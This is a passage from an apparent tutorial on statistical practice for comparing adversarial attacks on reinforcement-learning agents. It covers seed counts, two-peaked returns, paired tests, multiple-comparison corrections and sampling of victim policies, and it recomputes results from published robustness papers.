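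Small pilots tend to underestimate the standard deviation, and therefore the number of runs needed. In another of their examples, 17 runs were necessary, but an unlucky pilot of five would have led the experimenter to choose seven. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 and a final sample larger than the formula requires. For roughly normal differences, multiplying the formula's n by 1.4 after a pilot of 20 gives enough seeds in four cases out of five. After a pilot of five, the same success rate requires a factor of 2.4.

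### Why returns under attack often have two peaks

A walking robot under attack often either falls within the first hundred steps or recovers and walks until the time limit. It earns reward at every step, so its returns form a low cluster and a high cluster with few in between. The same can happen in the simulated highway in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schott, Hajri and Lamprier, 2021), where an episode ends at a collision or at the time limit.

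If a share p of episodes ends in a fall with return L, and the rest reach a return of H, then

mean = H − p(H − L)

standard deviation = (H − L) × √(p(1 − p))

With H = 3,000 and L = 500, an attacker that causes a fall in half of the episodes produces returns with a mean of 1,750 and a standard deviation of 1,250. No episode has a return near 1,750, but the mean is still a useful measure of the attacker's strength because every additional fall per 100 episodes lowers it by 25 points. Detecting a difference of 100 points therefore means detecting four more falls per 100 episodes.

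A t-interval is still fairly accurate for a distribution with two peaks as long as the sample contains plenty of episodes from both, because the average of 50 such episodes is already close to normal. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) measured how often six tests report a difference between samples with the same true mean or median. The t-test did not give too many false positives when both samples came from the same distribution, split evenly between two peaks.

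Rare falls are a more serious problem because a small sample can miss them entirely. Patterson and colleagues trained agents on a task called PuddleWorld, where about 5% of runs end in very poor performance. Ten runs include none of these failures about 60% of the time, and the sample then overestimates the mean and underestimates the spread. In one such sample, the t-interval and the bootstrap interval (explained below) both missed the true mean. A more cautious interval included it, but was so wide that telling two algorithms apart took up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. The only remedy the researchers found was to collect more runs.

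The same arithmetic applies to episodes. If an attacker makes the robot fall in one of every 20 episodes on average, a run of 50 episodes has an 8% chance of showing no falls. When 50 episodes show no falls, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true fall rate is 5.8%. In the example, falls at that rate would lower the victim's average score by 145 points.

### When to add something to the mean

The median can mislead when returns have two peaks. Suppose a robot scores 3,000 when it stays upright and 500 when it falls. If the share of episodes with a fall rises from 49% to 51%, the median drops from 3,000 to 500, while the mean drops by 50. The median is more helpful when a few extreme returns dominate the mean, for example when a robot slides off the map and receives an enormous penalty.

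The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for combining scores from many games, where its confidence interval is much narrower than the median's. Patterson and colleagues warn that for a single task it may hide the failures that matter. If an attacker makes the robot fall in 20% of episodes and has no effect in the others, the interquartile mean stays at 3,000.

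For safety tests, a lower-tail average, such as the mean score over the worst 5% of episodes, is better suited than the overall mean. Suppose a policy scores 3,000 in every episode when it isn't attacked. Attacker A takes 150 points off every episode, while attacker B doesn't affect 19 episodes in 20 and reduces the other to zero. Both lower the overall mean to 2,850, but the average of the worst 5% of episodes is 2,850 under A and 0 under B. The lower-tail average uses only 10 of every 200 episodes, so it needs its own confidence interval and many more episodes than the overall mean does.

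*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes performance profiles, which plot the full distribution of scores with an uncertainty band. For attackers, the curve can show the share of episodes with a return above each threshold. If attacker A's curve lies below attacker B's at every threshold, A is stronger by the mean, the median and the lower-tail average. If the curves cross, the stronger attacker may depend on which of these measures the experimenter chooses.

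### When 50 episodes are worth one

These calculations apply only if the episodes can differ. But a greedy victim in a deterministic game plays the same episode every time it starts from the same state, even under most attacks. Zhang and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker always gives the same false observation in the same true state, and they note that many published attacks do this. All 50 episodes then have the same return, so they give no more information than one episode.

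The standard deviation in this case is correctly zero, because one episode is enough to know the return from that starting position exactly. But it doesn't show how the attackers would rank from any other position. A small positive standard deviation can be more misleading. If rounding on the GPU changes a few nearly tied actions, the returns will differ slightly, and the experiment will look both random and precise.

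Counting the distinct returns under each attacker shows whether episodes are repeating. If they are, the experimenter can vary the start, as Nagarajan and colleagues did with their opening sequences. If the game has 30 possible openings, all equally likely, the experimenter can run every one and compute the average return without sampling error.

A similar mistake is to count four runs of a noisy attacker on each of 50 seeds as 200 independent episodes. The experimenter should average the four runs on each seed and analyse the resulting 50 averages.

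### One table, three analyses

In this invented example, the robot either walks until the time limit and earns a return of about 3,000, or falls early and earns a few hundred.

| Seed | Return under A | Return under B | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,050 | 3,150 | −100 |
| 2 | 450 | 500 | −50 |
| 3 | 500 | 3,100 | −2,600 |
| 4 | 3,100 | 3,050 | 50 |
| 5 | 400 | 600 | −200 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 3,150 | −150 |
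| 7 | 650 | 3,050 | −2,400 |
| 8 | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| 9 | 3,100 | 3,150 | −50 |
| 10 | 350 | 450 | −100 |
| Mean | 1,520 | 2,070 | −550 |

The median return is 625 under A and 3,050 under B, a gap of 2,425. The median of the paired differences is −100. Neither figure is close to the mean difference of −550.

The paired t-interval uses only the last column. The differences have a standard deviation of 1,033, so the standard error is 1,033/√10, or 327. The 95% interval is the mean difference plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, which runs from −1,289 to 189. It includes zero, and the p-value is 0.13.

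The *bootstrap* resamples the data to estimate how much the mean would vary between experiments. The program draws ten seeds at random from the table, with repeats allowed, and averages their differences. It has to draw whole seeds so that each return under A stays paired with the return under B from the same seed. It repeats this 10,000 times and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the averages. The remaining averages run from about −1,265 to −40, an interval that excludes zero.

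The *sign-flip permutation test* assumes that the attackers are interchangeable. Swapping the labels A and B on any seed would then give equally likely data and change only the sign of that seed's difference. Ten seeds allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs. In 42 of them the mean is at least 550 away from zero, so the p-value is 42/1,024, or 0.041. With more seeds, a random sample of 10,000 combinations is enough.

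The bootstrap and the sign-flip test both indicate a difference, but the t-interval does not. The disagreement comes from seeds 3 and 7, which account for 5,000 of the 5,500 total points. On both seeds, the robot fell under A and finished under B. None of the ten seeds showed the opposite, so no bootstrap sample can include it, although it may well happen on an eleventh seed. The bootstrap interval is therefore too narrow at the top.

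The sign-flip test does include combinations in which seeds 3 and 7 count against A. Those two seeds have the same sign in half of all combinations, so alone they are very weak evidence. The low p-value comes mainly from the eight small differences, six of which are negative. The p-value is reasonable evidence that the attackers are not interchangeable, but it is little evidence about whether A causes more falls, which make up most of the 550 points.

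Ten seeds are too few to settle this. If the smallest difference that matters is 300, the sample-size formula gives 93 seeds, and running more would be prudent because the pilot was so small.

### Choosing an analysis and checking it

Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons because it assumes little about the data. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two samples to have unequal spread. In their 2019 simulations, the bootstrap gave far too many false positives in small samples, and they advise against using it with fewer than 50 results per algorithm, or a permutation test with fewer than 10. They tested unpaired versions, but a bootstrap of paired differences also relies on a small sample to represent the whole distribution. With a hundred or more test seeds and no very rare failures, the paired t-interval and the bootstrap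 usually agree closely, so the choice between them matters less than the number of seeds.

Rank tests such as the Mann-Whitney test are a worse choice for comparing attackers, even though they are often recommended for data that are not normal. In the same simulations, their false-positive rate exceeded 10% for two-peaked data when one sample had twice the spread of the other. When one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, the rate rose further as the samples grew. Two attackers can easily produce return distributions with different shapes, for example when one makes the victim fail almost every time and the other only sometimes.

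False positives occur in practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one training algorithm ten times with the same settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a difference between the groups with a p-value of 0.0016. In 2018, Colas and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.031 when they compared two sets of five runs of the same program, which they had initially presented as two algorithms.

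They also measured this error rate by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and counting how often a test reported a difference. For paired data, an experimenter can take a few hundred differences from the development seeds and subtract their mean, so that the true difference is zero. The experimenter then draws many random samples of the planned size and runs the analysis on each. If the analysis reports a difference in 10% of samples, its nominal 5% error rate can't be trusted for these returns.

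### When the outcome is success or failure

For some tasks, the result of an episode is whether the victim failed, for example by falling, crashing or missing its goal. *McNemar's test* compares two attackers on such outcomes. It uses only the discordant seeds, on which the victim failed under one attacker and succeeded under the other. If the attackers are equally strong, the victim is equally likely to have failed under either one on each discordant seed.

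In the table of ten seeds, both discordant seeds went against the victim under A. Two fair coin tosses match half the time, so the p-value is 0.5. The test needs at least six discordant seeds to reach significance at the 5% level, since even five that all go the same way give a p-value of 0.0625.

A larger invented example has 100 seeds:

| | Fell under B | Finished under B |
|---|---|---|
| Fell under A | 40 | 12 |
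| Finished under A | 3 | 45 |

The robot fell on 52 of the 100 seeds under attacker A and on 43 under attacker B. On 15 seeds it fell under only one of the attackers, and on 12 of those it was A. If either attacker were equally likely to cause the fall on such a seed, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would be 0.035. An unpaired test of 52% against 43% gives a p-value of 0.20.

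McNemar's test doesn't measure how large the difference is, so the report should also give the difference in failure rates, which is 9 percentage points here. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where b and c are the two discordant counts. This comes to 3.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 16 points.

### Several attackers and several budgets

A paper with five attackers and four perturbation budgets has 40 pairwise comparisons, ten at each budget. If all five attackers were equally strong, about two of the 40 would still be significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive would be 87% if the comparisons were independent.

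The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 40 needs a p-value below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% but requires more data. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.8, the number of seeds needed for 80% power rises from 113 to about 238.

Narrowing the question beforehand avoids most of the extra seeds. If the paper is about one new attacker, the experimenter can name one main budget and compare the new attacker with each of the four baselines. With four comparisons, Bonferroni's method tests each at 0.05/4 = 0.0125, which requires 161 seeds. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20, Bonferroni's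 method finds only the first difference significant, while Holm's finds the first two.

A correction for multiple comparisons is needed to claim that the new attacker beats at least one of the four baselines, because each extra baseline is another chance to succeed by luck. It isn't needed to claim that the attacker beats all four, since every test must then be significant at the 5% level, and adding baselines only makes that harder.

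Testing several budgets is worthwhile because the ranking of attackers may change. In highway experiments, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier found that attacks that used the victim's gradients to alter the traffic did more damage than trained adversaries when the permitted disturbance was small, and less when it was large. They suggest that an adversary has little to learn from at small budgets because the gain from a good attack is small compared with the noise in the environment. An average over all budgets would have hidden this reversal.

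Results at neighbouring budgets are usually similar, especially on shared seeds, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. A sign-flip test can account for this similarity. For each seed, the test randomly either flips the signs of the differences at all budgets or leaves them all unchanged. It then divides the mean difference at each budget by its standard error and records the largest absolute value. After 10,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold for every budget.

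### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking the result repeatedly also makes a false positive more likely. Suppose an experimenter runs 20 seeds at a time, tests after each batch and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the attackers are equally strong, the chance of a false positive is about 14% with five checks and about 19% with ten. The measured difference is also too large on average, because the experiment tends to stop when chance has increased the difference.

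It is simplest to fix n in advance and test once. When episodes are hard to collect, as on a real robot, a sequential design can require fewer by testing at planned points and stopping early if the difference is clear. With five planned checks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) combines this idea with permutation tests and a correction for comparing several algorithms. It adds a batch of runs at a time and stops when it can separate the algorithms or reaches a preset maximum. It separated soft actor-critic from PPO after five runs of each on HalfCheetah, but had not separated them on Hopper after 30, the maximum.

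For small samples, AdaStop's guarantee covers differences between whole distributions of scores, not specifically between their means. The sign-flip test on the ten seeds had the same limitation.

An experimenter can also keep adding seeds until the 95% interval is narrower than a width chosen beforehand. This does little harm in reasonably large samples because the rule doesn't depend on which attacker is ahead. Stopping once the interval excludes zero, however, is the same as stopping once the p-value falls below 0.05.

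Before testing starts, the experimenter also needs a rule for handling failed runs. If an attack drives the simulator into numerical errors, dropping those seeds removes some of the attacker's most damaging episodes. Patterson and colleagues advise against discarding or replacing such runs, and suggest giving them the lowest possible score when poor performance caused the failure.

### The minimum report

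A complete result fits in a few sentences. For example:

> Both attackers ran on the same 200 test seeds against one frozen PPO agent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The mean return was 1,180 under A (95% interval 1,096 to 1,264) and 1,320 under B (1,236 to 1,404). The mean paired difference, A minus B, was −140 (−193 to −87). The intervals cover variation between test seeds, but not variation from retraining either attacker or attacking another agent.

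The attackers' separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is well away from zero. A reader who saw only the separate intervals might conclude that the attackers are equal.

The last two sentences of the example matter because a 95% interval can describe several kinds of uncertainty. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier state clearly that they average 200 episodes for each of five seeds and compute a Student interval from the five averages, so n is 5, not 1,000. An interval over 1,000 episodes from a single agent might be much narrower, but it would leave out variation between agents, which you need several victims to measure.

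The report should include:

- the return for every seed under every attacker, and with no attacker, in a file that others can download;
- the number of seeds, how the experimenter chose it, and any seeds left out;
- the mean paired difference with its 95% interval, and the method used to compute it;
- what varied between the data points, and therefore what the interval covers;
- the number of comparisons, the correction, and any checks of the results before the end;
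- a plot of the distribution if the returns have two peaks or a long tail.

The file of returns is the most useful item, because readers can use it to try another test or look for rare failures.

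## From one trained policy to a claim about an attack method

An interval computed from 200 test seeds on one PPO agent applies only to that agent. Researchers usually want to make the broader claim that attack A is a stronger method than attack B. That claim also covers victim agents nobody has attacked yet, so it requires a sample of victim agents, just as a claim about future episodes requires a sample of episodes.

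### Two different claims

The claim "A beats B on this checkpoint" compares J(π, A) with J(π, B) for one frozen policy π. With enough episodes, we can estimate the difference to any precision. This comparison is sometimes enough, for example when a company is about to deploy one robot controller and wants to know which attack does the most damage to it. Results on a single policy can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that no attack within the budget can hurt policies trained in a certain way.

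"A is the stronger method" is a claim about the average of J(π, A) − J(π, B) over all the victims π that a training procedure could produce. Testing one victim gives one sample of this difference. Running more episodes against that victim estimates its difference more precisely, but doesn't show how much the difference varies across victims.

The gap between two attacks can vary widely from one trained policy to another. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attacked seven Hopper agents, each trained with a different method. Their learned attacker left a lower return than Robust Sarsa on all seven, but the gap ranged from 27 to 1,353 points. A researcher who tested only one of these agents could have reported either a tie or a large win, depending on the agent.

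### How the variance divides between victims and seeds

Let σv be the standard deviation, across victims, of the true mean difference between A and B. Let σe be the standard deviation of the paired differences across seeds on a single victim. If both attackers face V victims on n seeds each, then

Var(mean difference) = σv²/V + σe²/(Vn)

The number of seeds, n, appears only in the second term, so the variance approaches σv²/V as n grows. The table shows several ways to divide 1,000 episodes per attacker when σv is 300 and σe is 400. The last column uses Student's t-distribution with V − 1 degrees of freedom.

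| Victims | Seeds per victim | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | No estimate possible |
| 2 | 500 | 213 | ± 2,700 |
| 5 | 200 | 135 | ± 374 |
| 10 | 100 | 96 | ± 217 |
| 20 | 50 | 68 | ± 143 |

With one victim, the experimenter can calculate only the seed error, 400/√1,000, or about 13 points. That is the correct standard error for a claim about the checkpoint. For a claim about the method, the standard error is 300, but the experimenter can't calculate it from the data because σv can't be estimated from one victim. Two victims allow an estimate, but it is so imprecise that the interval is too wide to be useful.

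The sample-size formula for seeds also works for victims, with σv² + σe²/n as the variance. At 100 seeds per victim, an experimenter needs 18 victims to detect a true average difference of 200 points with 80% power, plus about two more because the variance is estimated from so few victims.

Victims cost more than episodes, so there is a best number of seeds for each one:

n = (σe/σv) × √(cost of one more victim / cost of one more seed)

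Zhang and colleagues trained each of their ordinary PPO agents for Hopper for 2 million steps. Testing a victim on another seed takes at most 2,000 steps, assuming one episode for each of two attackers and a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. At that limit, training a victim takes 1,000 times as many steps as testing another seed, and the best n is about 42 seeds per victim. Beyond that, the computation is better used to train another victim. If every victim also needs its own learned attackers, each victim takes more computation and the best n rises.

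The variance formula assumes that each victim has its own list of seeds. If ten victims all run on the same 100 seeds, an unusual list can shift all ten results together. In the worst case, where a seed affects every victim's difference equally, the standard error rises from 96 to 103. Both attackers should therefore run on the same seeds for a given victim, but each victim should have its own list.

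### What counts as another victim

Each additional victim needs its own training run. Checkpoints from one run don't count as separate victims, even when they behave very differently. Zhang and colleagues ran Robust Sarsa on one Hopper agent at five points in its training, and the agent's returns under attack were 716, 631, 1,089, 3,181 and 2,244. These checkpoints share the same initial weights and much of the same experience, so the spread in their returns can't be used to estimate the spread between training runs.

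A random seed can control the victim's training, the attacker's training or the episodes, and only the first use produces more trained victims. *SEBA* (2025), which attacks agents that control simulated robots from camera images, uses fixed pre-trained victims and averages its results over ten random seeds. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) give a usage example for their attack-testing library that loads one saved agent and lists three seeds. The library derives its episode seeds from these, so they add episodes on the same victim. Their benchmark has 192 combinations of attack and defence, but these don't add trained policies either.

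### Every attacker against every victim

In a *crossed design*, every attacker is tested against every victim. Some victims are fragile and lose a lot to any attacker. When two attackers are tested against the same victims, this fragility largely cancels out of the difference between their results, just as the effect of a hard seed does when they share seeds.

Suppose victims' mean returns have a standard deviation of 800 under either attacker. If A attacks ten victims and B attacks ten others, the standard error of the difference is at least 800 × √(2/10), or 358 points, however many episodes each attacker runs. If both attack the same ten victims, the standard error is 96 points in the example above, and only half as many victims need to be trained.

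Learned attackers add another source of variation, because retraining them changes the result. Let σa be the standard deviation that retraining both attackers against the same victim would add to the difference. An attacker with access to its victim normally trains against that victim. With R training runs of each method per victim,

Var(mean difference) = σv²/V + σa²/(VR) + σe²/(VRn)

If σa is 200, the standard error for ten victims with one run of each method per victim rises from 96 to 115. Running each method a second time on every victim lowers it to 106, but spreading the same 20 runs per method over 20 victims lowers it to 82. If a method trains 100 attackers and keeps the strongest, the whole search counts as one run in this formula.

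A different formula applies when the same trained attackers face all the victims. An attacker without access to its target has to work this way. In their tests of such attacks, Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to another policy for the same game, and they ran every combination. A lucky attacker run then affects the results on every victim, so only more attacker runs can average it out:

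Var(mean difference) = σv²/V + σa²/R + σe²/(VRn)

(This leaves out a term for how well particular attackers happen to suit particular victims. That term shrinks as VR grows.) With one run per method and σa = 200, the standard error stays above 200 even with a thousand victims. Counting combinations exaggerates the evidence, since only three policies are needed to give six pairs of source and target.

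### Resampling whole victims

In this invented example, attackers A and B each face eight victims on 100 seeds per victim. The table gives the mean paired difference, A minus B, for each victim.

| Victim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −420 | −310 | −180 | −90 | 60 | −250 | −510 | 140 |

The average is −195, so A looks stronger. The eight values have a standard deviation of 225, which gives a standard error of 225/√8, or 80. With the multiplier of 2.36 for eight victims, the 95% interval runs from −383 to −7.

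Treating the 800 paired differences as independent would give a standard error of about 16 and an interval from −226 to −164. That interval is six times too narrow for a claim about the method, because the 100 differences for each victim share that victim's peculiarities. Schott and colleagues avoid this mistake by computing their intervals from seed averages rather than single episodes.

A bootstrap has to keep the same grouping. Each resample draws eight victims with replacement and takes all 100 paired differences for each one, rather than drawing individual seeds. If the same trained attackers faced every victim, the bootstrap also has to resample the attacker runs.

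Here the bootstrap interval runs from about −340 to −50, which is narrower than the t-interval. It is too narrow because eight victims rarely include the extremes, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for that. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap on fewer than 50 results, and their advice applies to victims too, since each victim now counts as one result. With five to 20 victims, a t-interval on the victims' means is safer.

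More episodes would hardly help. If σe is 400, seed error contributes 400²/100 = 1,600 of the total variance of about 50,700 among the eight values. Removing it completely would lower the standard error from 80 to 78.

### How studies have chosen their victims

For each game and training algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random initialisations. They kept up to three of those that scored within 80% of the best. For some combinations, such as the game Seaquest with the training algorithm A3C, only one policy qualified.

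This rule uses clean scores alone, so it doesn't directly favour any attacker, and it excludes policies that never learned the game. The results therefore apply to successful training runs, which is reasonable because nobody would deploy the failures. Three victims are too few for a useful interval, and results from one victim support only a claim about that checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues trained many more victims in 2020, with at least 15 agents using ordinary PPO and at least 15 using SA-PPO on each of three robot tasks. SA-PPO adds a penalty for changing actions when the observation changes slightly. They attacked all of these agents, but their plots show each agent's return only under its strongest attack. This is the right choice for their aim of comparing the two training methods, but readers can't tell which attacker is stronger because the plots don't identify the attack behind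 each value. A file with every agent's return under every attack would have let readers compare the attackers on the same agents.

For their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method on each task. They ran random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa on all 21, ranked the agents by their lowest return, and picked the median agent. They then ran the learned attacker on that agent only.

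Reporting the median agent reduces the risk of choosing an unusual victim, so the published returns should be fairly typical. But the median doesn't provide σv, so a reader can't tell whether the learned attacker's lead would hold on the other 20 agents. The choice of agent also depends on the attacks used for the ranking, since the median agent under four older attacks may not be the median under a new one.

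Picking the most robust of the 21 agents would have been worse. That agent would rank first partly because it was unusually resistant to the four older attacks used in the ranking. It would be less resistant to an attack left out of the ranking, so that attack would look stronger by comparison than it really is.

The learned attacker was tested against only one agent because each test requires many training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers per victim, so covering all 21 agents would have taken 2,100 to 4,200 runs for each method and task. Training ten attackers against each of ten agents would take only 100 runs. The attacker found for each agent would be less damaging, but the results could support a claim about the method.

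### Combining tasks and defences

Returns from different tasks have different scales. The ordinary PPO agents in the 2021 paper have clean returns of 7,117 on HalfCheetah and 3,167 on Hopper, so a plain average would give HalfCheetah more weight for no good reason. The usual solution is to divide by the clean return:

share lost = (clean return − return under attack) / clean return

Comparing losses as percentages of clean return works poorly when the victim was weak to begin with. In the 2020 paper, one of the Hopper agents trained under constant attack has a clean return of only 6.1. Robust Sarsa lowered it to 3.8, a loss of 2.3 points, or 38%. The critic attack lowered the ordinary Hopper agent's return from 3,168 to 1,799, a loss of 1,369 points, or 43%.

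Negative clean returns are an even bigger problem. A Walker2d agent trained in the same way scored −113 without an attack and −114.4 under Robust Sarsa. The formula gives a loss of −1.2%, as if the attack had helped the victim. Using the absolute value of the clean return corrects the sign, but the agent already performed so badly that an attack could barely make it worse.

Weak victims can also distort a count of wins. Zhang and colleagues compared Robust Sarsa with a version that lacks the penalty for unstable value estimates on 25 victims. Robust Sarsa produced the lower mean return on 19, the other version did on five, and they tied on one. But six of the 19 wins were against agents trained under attack whose clean returns lay between −113 and 234. Without those six, Robust Sarsa wins 13 to five, so it still looks better, but less consistently.

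The simplest remedy is to set a minimum clean return before running any attack, as Huang and colleagues did, and to report how many victims failed to reach it. Another is to measure the loss of every victim in a task on the same scale, such as the difference between a competent agent's clean return and a random agent's return. A loss of 2.3 points on Hopper would then be roughly 0.1%. Mohan and colleagues include normalised degradation among their library's metrics, and readers should check such figures against the clean returns.

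Averaging over tasks also changes what the interval covers. Researchers choose tasks because they are standard and convenient, so four robot tasks are not a random sample of all tasks and are better treated as fixed. If the normalised difference has a standard error of 0.04 on each of the four tasks, their average has a standard error of √(4 × 0.04²)/4 = 0.02. The claim then extends to new victims on those four tasks, but not to a fifth task.

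A defence that filters observations changes the victim, even if the policy's weights stay the same. One defence in Mohan and colleagues' library averages the last three observations. Suppose attacker A reverses its perturbation at every step (+ε, −ε, +ε), while attacker B always adds +ε. Averaging cuts A's perturbation to a third of its size and leaves B's unchanged. A might be stronger than B without the filter but weaker with it, so results with and without the defence belong in separate rows.

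### When the order reverses between victims

In the example with eight victims, B was stronger on two. If σe is 400, each victim's mean difference has a standard error of 40, so the 140-point lead on victim 8 is unlikely to be chance. An average is still useful, because we know of nothing that distinguishes those two victims from the rest. The report should also give the spread across victims. If the true differences are roughly normal, B would be stronger on about one new victim in five.

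The ranking of real attackers can also change from one policy to another. In the 2021 experiments, the critic attack was stronger than random noise against the ordinary Hopper agent, reducing its reward to 1,464 compared with 2,101. Against the SA-PPO agent, random noise was stronger, with a reward of 2,710 compared with 3,789 under the critic attack. Both gaps are more than four standard errors wide, so variation between episodes can't explain the reversal.

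It is less clear that SA-PPO training caused the reversal, because the comparison includes only one agent per training method. In the 2020 paper, one SA-PPO agent for Hopper shows the same reversal, scoring 3,666 under the critic attack and 3,080 under random noise. Another scored 3,698 and 3,709, practically a tie. Testing several agents trained with each method would show whether the reversal comes from the training method or from particular agents.

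An average ranking should not be given when the order depends on a known property of the victims. On Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues attacked four agents without memory and three with a recurrent network:

| Walker2d victims | Robust Sarsa, mean return | Learned attacker, mean return | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four without memory | 2,556 | 1,735 | Learned attacker, on all four |
| Three recurrent | 2,572 | 2,883 | Robust Sarsa, on all three |

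Over all seven agents, the learned attacker is ahead by 336 points. That figure depends on how many agents of each kind the paper happened to include. If nearly three-quarters of the agents had been recurrent, the two attackers would have tied, and if the share had been larger still, Robust Sarsa would have been ahead.

Robust Sarsa's lead on the recurrent agents averages 311 points, with a standard error of about 108 if the episodes were independent. The learned attacker had the larger search, so search size doesn't explain why it lost. But three agents are a small sample, and on the other three tasks the learned attacker was stronger against eight of nine recurrent agents. The defensible summary for Walker2d ranks the attackers separately for each kind of victim and notes that the recurrent result needs more agents.

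Average ranks have the same problem. Suppose attack A beats attack B by 10 points on each of three tasks and loses by 2,000 on a fourth with a similar reward scale. A has the better average rank, 1.25 against 1.75, although B does far more damage overall. Someone who used average rank to choose an attack for a safety test on the fourth task would pick the weaker one.

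## Published comparisons, recomputed

Published figures for attack strength are averages over anywhere from five to 1,000 episodes. Huang and colleagues averaged over ten episodes in 2017, and Qiaoben and colleagues averaged over five for their Atari results. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, averaged over 1,000 on Atari games but only 50 on simulated robots. The table shows how they and seven other groups chose victims, episodes and seeds.

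| Work | Victims | Episodes per figure | Spread and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | One agent per training method and task | 50 | ± is the standard deviation over episodes; seeds not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Median of 21 agents per training method and task | 50 | ± is the standard deviation over episodes; seeds not stated |
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | One agent per training method and task | 50 or 1,000 | ± is the standard deviation over episodes |
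| Schott, Hajri and Lamprier, 2021 | Five seeds | 200 per seed | Student interval from the five seed averages |
| Fujimoto and colleagues, 2024 | Frozen Atari agents | 100 games | Same seeds with and without the attack |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | Agent from the median training seed | 20 | Standard deviation over episodes |
| Ahmed, 2026 | Three policies | 30, with four agents in each | Same maps for every restart; test seeds kept apart from tuning seeds |
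| Mohan and colleagues, 2026 | Agents from three training algorithms | Chosen by the user | Same episode seeds for every attack |

The standard error of each mean in the two papers by Zhang and colleagues is its standard deviation divided by √50 (about 7.1). Neither paper lists returns by seed, so the calculations below treat the episodes under two attackers as independent. If the attackers shared seeds and their returns were positively correlated, the standard errors of the differences between attackers are smaller than those calculated here.

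### Does adding MAD to Robust Sarsa help?

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues combined their two attacks, Robust Sarsa (RS) and MAD, into a hybrid called RS+MAD. It searches for the false observation that minimises

α × (critic's value of the victim's action) + (1 − α) × (MAD loss)

where the MAD loss falls as the victim's action moves away from its usual one. They tried several values of α and reported the lowest return. The table compares the hybrid with RS alone. SA-PPO appears in two versions because they trained it in two ways. One version uses a noisy gradient search to find the largest change in action that the budget permits, and the other computes an upper bound on that change.

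| Agent | RS | RS+MAD | Lead of RS+MAD | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary PPO | 779.4 | 733.8 | 45.6 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO (search) | 1,403.3 | 1,415.4 | −12.1 | 12.8 | −0.9 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO (bound) | 1,235.8 | 1,224.2 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Walker2d, ordinary PPO | 913.7 | 926.8 | −13.1 | 12.1 | −1.1 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO (search) | 2,605.6 | 2,468.4 | 137.2 | 246 | 0.6 |
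| Walker2d, SA-PPO (bound) | 2,168.2 | 2,076.1 | 92.1 | 133 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid, ordinary PPO | 1,036.0 | 884.1 | 151.9 | 78 | 1.9 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO (search) | 6,200.5 | 6,073.8 | 126.7 | 195 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO (bound) | 4,707.2 | 4,690.3 | 16.9 | 261 | 0.1 |

Only one of the nine gaps is clear. In the paper's six additional rows, for agents trained under attack, no gap exceeds 1.4 standard errors. Zhang and colleagues bold the lowest return in each row, including the hybrid's on Humanoid, where its lead is 17 points with a standard error of 261.

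The clear gap, on the ordinary Hopper agent, is only 1.4% of that agent's clean return. It is clear only because nearly every attacked episode ends with about the same score. The gap on the ordinary Humanoid agent is more than three times as large but much less certain, because the returns vary about ten times as much. Selection can't explain the Hopper lead, since even picking the lowest-scoring of 200 equally strong hybrids would gain only about 17 points by luck.

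At α = 1 the hybrid is identical to RS, so with a thorough search over α it should never do much worse than RS. But it did much worse against some agents trained with another algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). On Hopper, RS reduced the DDPG agent's return to 606 and the hybrid reduced it only to 2,056, a gap of 8.3 standard errors. On InvertedPendulum, the return was 92 under RS and 1,000 under the hybrid. Zhang and colleagues apparently did not try values of α close enough to 1 for those two agents.

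MAD can also be the stronger of the two attacks in the hybrid. On Reacher, a simulated arm, the DDPG agent's return was −21.7 under RS, −27.7 under MAD and −27.9 under the hybrid. The hybrid is 6.4 standard errors ahead of RS but only 0.2 ahead of MAD, so these results are not evidence that combining the attacks improved on MAD alone.

### The learned attacker against Robust Sarsa

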